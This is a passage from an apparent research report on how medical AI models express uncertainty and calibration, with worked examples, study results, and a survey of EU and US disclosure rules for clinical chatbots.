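A hospital can also ask a model how confident it is. This works with any commercial product, because it doesn't require access to word probabilities. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) first asked a model a medical question, then showed the model its own answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. The model generates the score as text, just as it generates the answer, so a model that writes "95" has not necessarily calculated anything that corresponds to 95%.

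Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that assigns similar probabilities to several diagnoses will tend to give different ones. Suppose ten answers about the man with chest pain name embolism six times, pneumonia three times and infarction (a heart attack) once. Embolism, the most common diagnosis, has 60% agreement.

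Agreement ignores how the other four answers are spread. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues devised, takes account of this. It puts answers with the same meaning into one group and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

$$
H=-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90\text{ nats}.
$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers named embolism and 2.30 if they named ten different diagnoses.

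The entropy is called "semantic" because the answers are grouped by meaning. Suppose three of the six embolism answers read "pulmonary embolism", two read "PE" and one reads "a clot in the lung". If software treated these as three different answers, the entropy would rise to 1.50 solely because of the wording. Another language model usually does the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other, and it can make mistakes. For example, "infarction" might mean a heart attack or lung damage caused by an embolism.

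Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers are embolism but the man has a torn aorta, the semantic entropy is 0, and treating him for embolism could kill him.

### A list with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) used a standard version for multiple-choice questions. With 99 practice questions, it would work as follows.

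1. For each practice question, take the probability that the model gave to the right option and subtract it from 1. The result is large when the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. The 90th is the threshold.
3. For a new question, subtract each option's probability from 1, and list every option whose result is no larger than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. With probabilities of 60% for embolism, 30% for pneumonia and 10% for infarction, the doctor would see the first two. In general, with $m$ practice questions and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the result in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and the guarantee is

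$$
P(\text{the list contains the right answer})\ge 1-\alpha.
$$

The guarantee holds no matter how bad the model is, as long as the new question is exchangeable with the practice questions, meaning that only chance determined which question was the new one. The new question's result is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the result is no larger than the threshold, so the right answer is on the list.

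This assumption can easily fail in hospitals. If staff set the threshold with summer cases, the lists could be less reliable during influenza season. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it can hold even if the lists are much less reliable for one group.

Mariya tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. The share of lists containing the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, but the lists were long. At a 90% target, Qwen's lists for English questions contained an average of 2.5 of the four options, and a quarter of them contained all four. Two-thirds of Jais's lists for Arabic questions contained every option. A list of every option always includes the right answer but is useless to a doctor. Qwen was right on only 56% of the English questions and Jais on 31% of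 the Arabic ones, and more accurate models would produce shorter lists.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers test an estimate of confidence by comparing it with how often the answers are right. The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups with similar confidence, then average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

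$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.
$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the model's average confidence in them. Suppose a model gives 200 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
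| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

$$
\text{ECE}=\frac{100}{200}\times 0.20+\frac{100}{200}\times 0.05=0.125.
$$

On average, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 12.5 points. ECE does not measure the direction of the gap, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. Boie and colleagues overlook this when they interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in every ten.

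The Brier score avoids groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$
\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2.
$$

Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The model in the example scores 0.25, exactly what it would have scored by giving 50% confidence to every answer. Had it given 70% and 55% instead of 90% and 60%, it would have scored 0.23. (Some papers, including Mariya's, add up the squared differences for all the options, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

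Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time could get an ECE of zero by giving every answer 70% confidence, but this wouldn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5. The model in the earlier example gets 0.58.

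*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 100% on one set of questions about medical images but was right 80.3% of the time. Because its confidence never varied, its AUROC was exactly 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most published AUROC values for ordinary factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

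Calibration is much easier to fix than this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Mariya used temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number to make extreme probabilities more moderate. Before scaling, Qwen was over 99% confident in its answers to 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. Scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error across the two models and languages. But afterward, Jais's confidence was close to its overall accuracy on almost every question, and its AUROC stayed at or below 0.60.

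### Current models on medical questions

Boie and colleagues published one of the broadest medical comparisons in June 2026. They asked six commercial models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
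| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. Specialty affected calibration more than the choice of model did. The average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of the error is probably due to chance, because with 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence every time would still have an average ECE of about 0.024.

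Results from smaller studies differ on whether GPT-5's confidence tracks its accuracy. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making*, which used real data from patients with a hip disorder, found that it did so closely. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave medium confidence even when it was right, and DeepSeek-R1 was sometimes highly confident in wrong decisions. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* found that GPT-5's confidence on a Polish gastroenterology exam was related to whether it was right, but that both models were markedly overconfident. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relationship between GPT-5's confidence and its accuracy (a correlation of −0.09). Some of the disagreement may arise because a correlation is hard to detect when a model is nearly always right and nearly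 always confident.

Newer models have replaced all of these, but they can still be overconfident. In a test of general question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in almost every answer. Its average confidence in 123 such answers was 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more from answer to answer.

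Some models are underconfident instead. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, not specifically medical. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, even though it was consistently underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and two models beat the human tester.

Where a hospital can get a model's word probabilities, they may be a better guide to its uncertainty than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 MedQA questions, and word probabilities had the better (lower) Brier score for every model. The difference was tiny for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10), and small models were badly overconfident with either method. The questions were multiple-choice, so the problem of synonyms didn't arise.

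### What training does to confidence

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, but that later training to make it an assistant worsened its calibration. Pre-training rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to words, whereas later training often rewards answers that people like, and people may prefer answers that sound sure.

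More capable models tend to be better calibrated. In Boie and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 did better than its two smaller versions. *ConfidenceBench* found that larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but that newer models were not always better than older ones. Boie and colleagues suspect that differences between companies' training methods explain some of their results, but they didn't test this.

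*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* tested several ways of prompting models for their confidence, and none consistently beat the basic methods. Further training to improve calibration is more promising than changing the prompt, but it has to work on unfamiliar cases too. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on questions about medical images, points out that a hospital must choose a confidence threshold before it uses a model. If the model's confidence is accurate only for the kinds of case in its training data, the threshold will let through wrong answers when a new kind of case appears.

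### How people read numbers and labels

Even an accurate estimate has to be shown in a form the user understands. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about designs for a chatbot that showed figures such as "85%". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview.

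Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct 100 mg. Different groups saw the answer with a label, a percentage, a speech bubble, sources alone, sources with a cautious or confident sentence, or no signal.

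High-confidence signals raised people's ratings of accuracy only slightly, from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Whether the answer was right changed the ratings by about as much. Trust ratings were slightly higher with "high" and "low" labels than with percentages, but this difference disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People rated the answer without having to act on it, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have taken the wrong dose.

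### How people read words

Most chatbots express doubt in words, if at all. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People evidently notice such phrases, but a developer would struggle to choose one that means "70% likely". The results for "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differ by 16 points, even though the phrases are close to synonyms.

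Without phrases that express uncertainty, people judge a model's confidence poorly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated that confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

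People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. They were also little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own confidence, based on their probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the probabilities contained information that the explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

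Steyvers and colleagues also produced explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They selected these cases from existing data and did not run a new trial of a matched system. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. A doctor might have that knowledge, and researchers have also tested confidence signals on clinicians.

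Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied hedges in answers to medical questions. They recruited 404 people online, most of whom saw an imaginary AI search engine's answers to eight yes-or-no questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. Two other groups saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the web.

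First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, though this reflects an AI that was wrong half the time. The first-person group also wanted to use the system less, so training a model on users' preferences may make it hedge too little.

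An exploratory analysis separated right AI answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often people gave the right answer themselves.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges were a net benefit only because the AI was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, random general hedges would lose about 10.5 points of accuracy on the right answers and gain only 1.5 on the wrong ones. A more accurate model therefore has to place its hedges more carefully.

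### Highlights and refusals

Highlighting can direct a reader to the uncertain parts of an answer. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each completed three tasks using AI-written code, displayed differently each time: with no highlights, with highlights on the words the AI had given the lowest probability, and with highlights on the words a programmer would be most likely to change. To identify the words most likely to be changed, the researchers recorded what other programmers had changed in the same code.

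| | No highlights | Improbable words | Likely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable words gave no measurable benefit. It often marked correct code where the AI could have continued in several ways, and it missed some obvious errors. People worked faster when likely changes were highlighted instead, and found those highlights more useful, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors highlighting likely changes, because few real tools could draw on other people's corrections to the same text. Still, the result suggests that software for discharge summaries should highlight what a pharmacist would probably correct, such as a doubtful dose, instead of every word the model could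 have phrased differently.

Highlights can have the same drawback as hedges. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

A model can also refuse to answer when its confidence is low. Qwen's error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when Mariya kept only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, but the other 80% went unanswered. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes a well-calibrated model that would have to give up more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer fewer than 400 and refuse to answer more than 375 that it would have got right.

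Boie and colleagues conclude that no single threshold suits every use. A dosing tool might reasonably refuse often if a pharmacist is available to answer instead. If there is nobody to call at night, the same refusals could leave a doctor guessing.

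## What do regulators require, and what can they do with it?

Companies choose much of what they disclose about their models, but laws in Europe and the United States now require some disclosures. For example, a small software firm might build a hospital chatbot using a large developer's language model. A doctor types in a patient's symptoms and blood results, and the chatbot lists possible diagnoses with links to guidelines. Under these laws, the developer, the firm and the hospital have different duties and owe information to different people.

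### What Europe requires of model developers

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 53 requires developers to disclose different information to different audiences.

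| Audience | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| The AI Office and national authorities, on request | How it trained and tested the model, the results of its evaluations, the model's size, computing power and energy use |
| Firms that build on the model | What the model can and cannot do, the tasks it is for, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

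The documentation for authorities combines a model report with evaluation results. The AI Office can therefore demand the number of parameters and the computing power, both of which Anthropic leaves out of its system card. The firm that makes the chatbot is entitled to a good understanding of the model's abilities and limits, but the Act's list of what the firm must receive doesn't include test scores. The hospital receives only the public summary directly from the developer.

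A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, but is still bound by Article 53 and must show compliance another way. Signing doesn't prove compliance either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, says that such codes do not create a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties.

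### High-risk systems and the right to an explanation

The chatbot itself comes under different rules. In Europe, software that helps doctors diagnose disease usually counts as a medical device. Under the AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software.

Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to give its buyers instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, and help the buyer interpret it. The hospital would therefore get a model report, a disaggregated evaluation and some help with explanations.

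Article 13 is not yet in force. The July regulation moved the starting date for medical devices and other regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, it moved the date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

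If the firm starts selling its chatbot before August 2028, it will be exempt until it makes a significant change to the design. A firm that replaces the underlying language model every few months would probably lose the exemption quickly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest.

Article 13, as now written, may never apply to the chatbot. The July regulation lets the Commission limit this and other duties where the medical device rules already give equal protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where most high-risk duties don't apply directly. The July regulation has already done this for machinery. The firm still has to meet the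 medical device rules, which require clinical evidence and instructions for use.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients but not diagnosis in general. A patient whom a triage program sent to the back of the queue could therefore ask the hospital to explain, but a patient who received a wrong diagnosis made with a chatbot's help could not use Article 86.

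The July regulation did not change Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so the right to an explanation probably has little practical effect before then. Even after that, the hospital will have to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It won't have to give a faithful explanation of how the model produced its output.

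### The American label for predictive tools

The closest thing to a compulsory model card in American hospitals is about to disappear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies hospitals' patient-record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. Since January 2025, its developers have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These attributes amount to a model report with evaluation results, and include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

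The duty has a large gap because it applies only to tools that developers supply as part of certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). Doctors are entitled to the 31 attributes if the hospital's records company includes the diagnostic chatbot in its product, but not if the hospital buys the same chatbot separately from the small firm.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the requirement, according to its summary of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives two of ONC's reasons: a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

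Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC retreated from much of its wider plan, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. But ONC went ahead with removing the requirement for AI model cards, a change that Pennic (2026) lists among the main ones in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The final version of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) came out on 28 October. The requirement ends on 28 December, so in early December it is still formally in force.

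ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms belongs under other rules. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the main readers had always been the hospital committees that buy tools and check their safety, not bedside clinicians. Clinicians' rare use of the cards doesn't answer that objection. The expected saving of $1.55 billion doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the whole rule and not just the model cards.

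A hospital can still ask for the 31 attributes in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking again at every update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small clinic probably has less bargaining power. A federal rule against discrimination also still requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use, but it does not require the makers of those tools to help them.

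### The FDA's test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Whether the chatbot counts as a device depends partly on how well its maker explains it. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria.

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
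3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that FDA revised twice in January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For independent review, it recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. It also recommends describing the method, data and validation results in plain language, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, it recommends that the software show relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data. The guidance also warns against information overload and advises makers to put the facts that matter most for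 the decision first.

This is the only one of the rules that draws on all four approaches, though it covers uncertainty only slightly. A warning that a blood result is missing gives a doctor a reason to doubt the diagnosis, but not an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

The main change in 2026 is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer, if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion. One of the agency's examples, a tool that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, is very close to the imaginary chatbot. It may name just one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, and a clinician has to review the result and make the final decision.

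The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. So the firm probably can't avoid the device rules if it sells the chatbot for clinicians to use with patients who arrive at an emergency department with sudden chest pain, though it probably can if the patients have had joint pain for months. A version that advises patients directly would be a device in either case.

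The boundary between software that counts as a device and software that doesn't is unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical". At a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that an acute care setting doesn't by itself make software a device.

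The same official said a tool based on a large language model may pass the test if it sufficiently enables independent review. When asked what usability testing would show this, he said the agency had no specific recommendations but might ask a company for such evidence. A company could pass by giving doctors the means to check a diagnosis, without showing that doctors actually check it or catch errors. A link to a guideline might be enough even if the guideline had no influence on the model's answer.

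Language models may have more trouble with the second criterion. The FDA still regulates software that gives a specific diagnosis if nobody can verify that the information behind it comes from well-understood and accepted sources. A chatbot that draws only on named guidelines could probably meet this standard, but it would be harder to show that one answering from its training does, since much of that training was on undisclosed web pages.

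If the chatbot is a device, the firm generally has to submit evidence to the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on what companies should submit for devices that use AI. The agency asks them to describe the model and its data and to report performance in relevant groups of patients, and suggests including a model card in the product's labelling. Separate guidance lets a company seek advance approval for planned updates, which could suit a firm that expects to change its model often.

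Mesinovic and colleagues propose stricter explanation requirements for riskier uses. Discharge summaries would need basic traceability, decision support would need step-by-step reasons checked against guidelines, and software that triages patients on its own would need full auditability. The FDA's test creates a different incentive, because a firm that explains its chatbot well enough may avoid an FDA review of whether it works.

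### California and the White House

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

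The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Harm from a model that misdiagnoses patients one at a time would not count, however many patients it affected in total. The report may help the firm choose a model, but the law doesn't require it to cover medical accuracy.

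The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. A hospital will benefit from the auditors' work only if someone publishes the findings or acts on them.

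### One chatbot under every rule

The table applies each rule to the imaginary chatbot. "Developer" means the company that makes the language model, and "firm" means the company that turns it into a chatbot.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who would disclose what, and to whom | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | In force | The developer gives test results to the AI Office on request, a description of the model to the firm and a summary of training content to the public | Model report, evaluation results |
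| AI Act, Article 13 | From August 2028 for medical devices | The firm gives the hospital instructions that cover accuracy, risks and how to interpret answers | Model report, evaluation results, explanations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Little effect before December 2027 | The hospital explains a decision to a patient, but only if it uses the chatbot for something like emergency triage | Explanations |
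| ONC source attributes | End on 28 December | The records company gives users 31 facts, if it supplies the chatbot | Model report, evaluation results |
| FDA test of independent review | Law in force; guidance not binding | The firm gives doctors the basis of each suggestion, if it wants to avoid the device rules | All four, but little on uncertainty |
| FDA device rules | In force | The firm gives the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness, if the chatbot is a device | Model report, evaluation results |
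| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer publishes the model's uses and a summary of its catastrophic risks | Model report, some evaluation results |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer opens its controls to outside auditors | None directly |

None of these rules requires anyone to show a doctor how confident the model is in a particular answer, or to prove that the confidence is well calibrated. Most of the rules concern documents that the doctor will never read. In the United States, a doctor is most likely to get useful information about a particular answer if the firm is trying to keep its product outside the FDA's device rules.

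### Late and missing reports

Companies have not always kept their voluntary promises. In 2023, several leading developers told the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes two lapses from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some people argued that Google had kept its word because the commitment did not require the report to come out with the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model.

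Two cases can't show how common such lapses are, but they show how much depends on wording. SB 53 addresses timing by requiring the report no later than the release. It leaves some room for the other defence, because a model below the computing-power threshold needs no report. Since companies often keep their computing power secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

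It is too early to judge compliance with most of the European duties. The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and Article 13 does not yet apply.

A US trial of a different kind of medical AI gives some idea of what checks can uncover. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands, which it did not announce publicly, to four of the six companies involved over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

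In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these may not have been AI mistakes, since a cautious system might pass every doubtful case to a person. But the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denied treatment, so the public has good reason to want these figures.

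### Responsibility without power

The concern that disclosure can shift the burden of safety to users predates Liao and Vaughan's warning. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that seeing inside a system is different from being able to hold anyone accountable for it. Transparency often relies on individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it. If they have no power to change the system, disclosure may achieve little, and the company can claim that it warned them. Ananny and Crawford also pointed out that a system can change after inspection, which is a particular problem with language models.

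The FDA's test shows how this could happen in a hospital. Suppose the firm discloses that it tested the chatbot on very few patients over 80. A doctor with an 85-year-old patient then knows to be careful, but she didn't choose the chatbot and can't retrain it. If she follows a wrong suggestion, the firm can point out that it gave her all the information she needed to review that suggestion. The disclosure has helped keep the chatbot outside the device rules and left her with more of the responsibility. The end of the source attributes will shift work to hospitals in a similar way, because they will have to request and check information that developers used to have to provide.

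Supporters of disclosure reply that nobody can audit a system without information about it. Transformer argues that published test methods let outside experts spot mistakes that even well-meaning companies miss. It cites an independent analyst who examined OpenAI's tests of whether its o1-preview model could help people make biological weapons. The analyst could not tell from the published tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Nobody outside the company could have raised that doubt if OpenAI had not published the tests. In the same article, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complains that AI companies assess their own work.

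Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about who receives the information. The doctor with the 85-year-old patient can do little with a report on the chatbot's weaknesses except be careful. A hospital committee can refuse to buy the chatbot, and a regulator can make the firm fix it or stop selling it. But a regulator needs enough skilled staff to use the information, and Mesinovic and colleagues call for dedicated auditing capacity at agencies such as the FDA and within companies.

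Under the July regulation, when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office can inspect the company's offices, question its staff, fine it, and order it to explain the system and provide access to it. These powers cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but not systems related to medical devices. If OpenAI sold a diagnostic chatbot as a medical device in Europe, national authorities would have to supervise it under the AI Act. The EU gave delays in setting up those authorities as one reason for postponing the rules.

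## Do documentation and accuracy figures change clinicians' trust?

American regulators dropped the model-card requirement partly because clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. This doesn't show whether reading a card would change a clinician's mind. The most relevant experiments tested a few sentences or figures about simpler models, not full reports on language models.

### Advice first, documentation second

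Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, built a mock decision tool for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Thirty-two physicians used it to choose between two treatments, labelled only "red" and "blue", for 12 versions of the same 62-year-old man. The versions differed in his general fitness, his kidney and lung disease, and the genetic risk of his cancer. The physicians received information about each version in stages.

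1. The physicians saw the results of a randomised trial. Patients on red always went longer before their cancer worsened, and side effects were similar. A banner showed whether this patient would have qualified for the trial.
2. They saw a machine-learning model's predictions for this particular patient.
3. They read a short text on whether the model had learned from similar patients and how well it had performed on outside data.
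4. For three versions, they learned whether the model had managed to reproduce the trial's findings on a matched group of real-world patients.

After each stage, the physicians chose a treatment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. From the second stage on, they also rated the model's reliability. The text in the third stage amounted to a very short model report with evaluation results. The researchers invented the data for both the trial and the model, which was not a language model.

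In six versions, the model contradicted the trial by predicting no survival benefit from red. The table shows how many physicians changed their choice after seeing this prediction but before learning anything about the model's quality.

| Patient would have qualified for the trial | Model had learned from similar patients | Side effects the model predicted | Changed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Similar | 66% |
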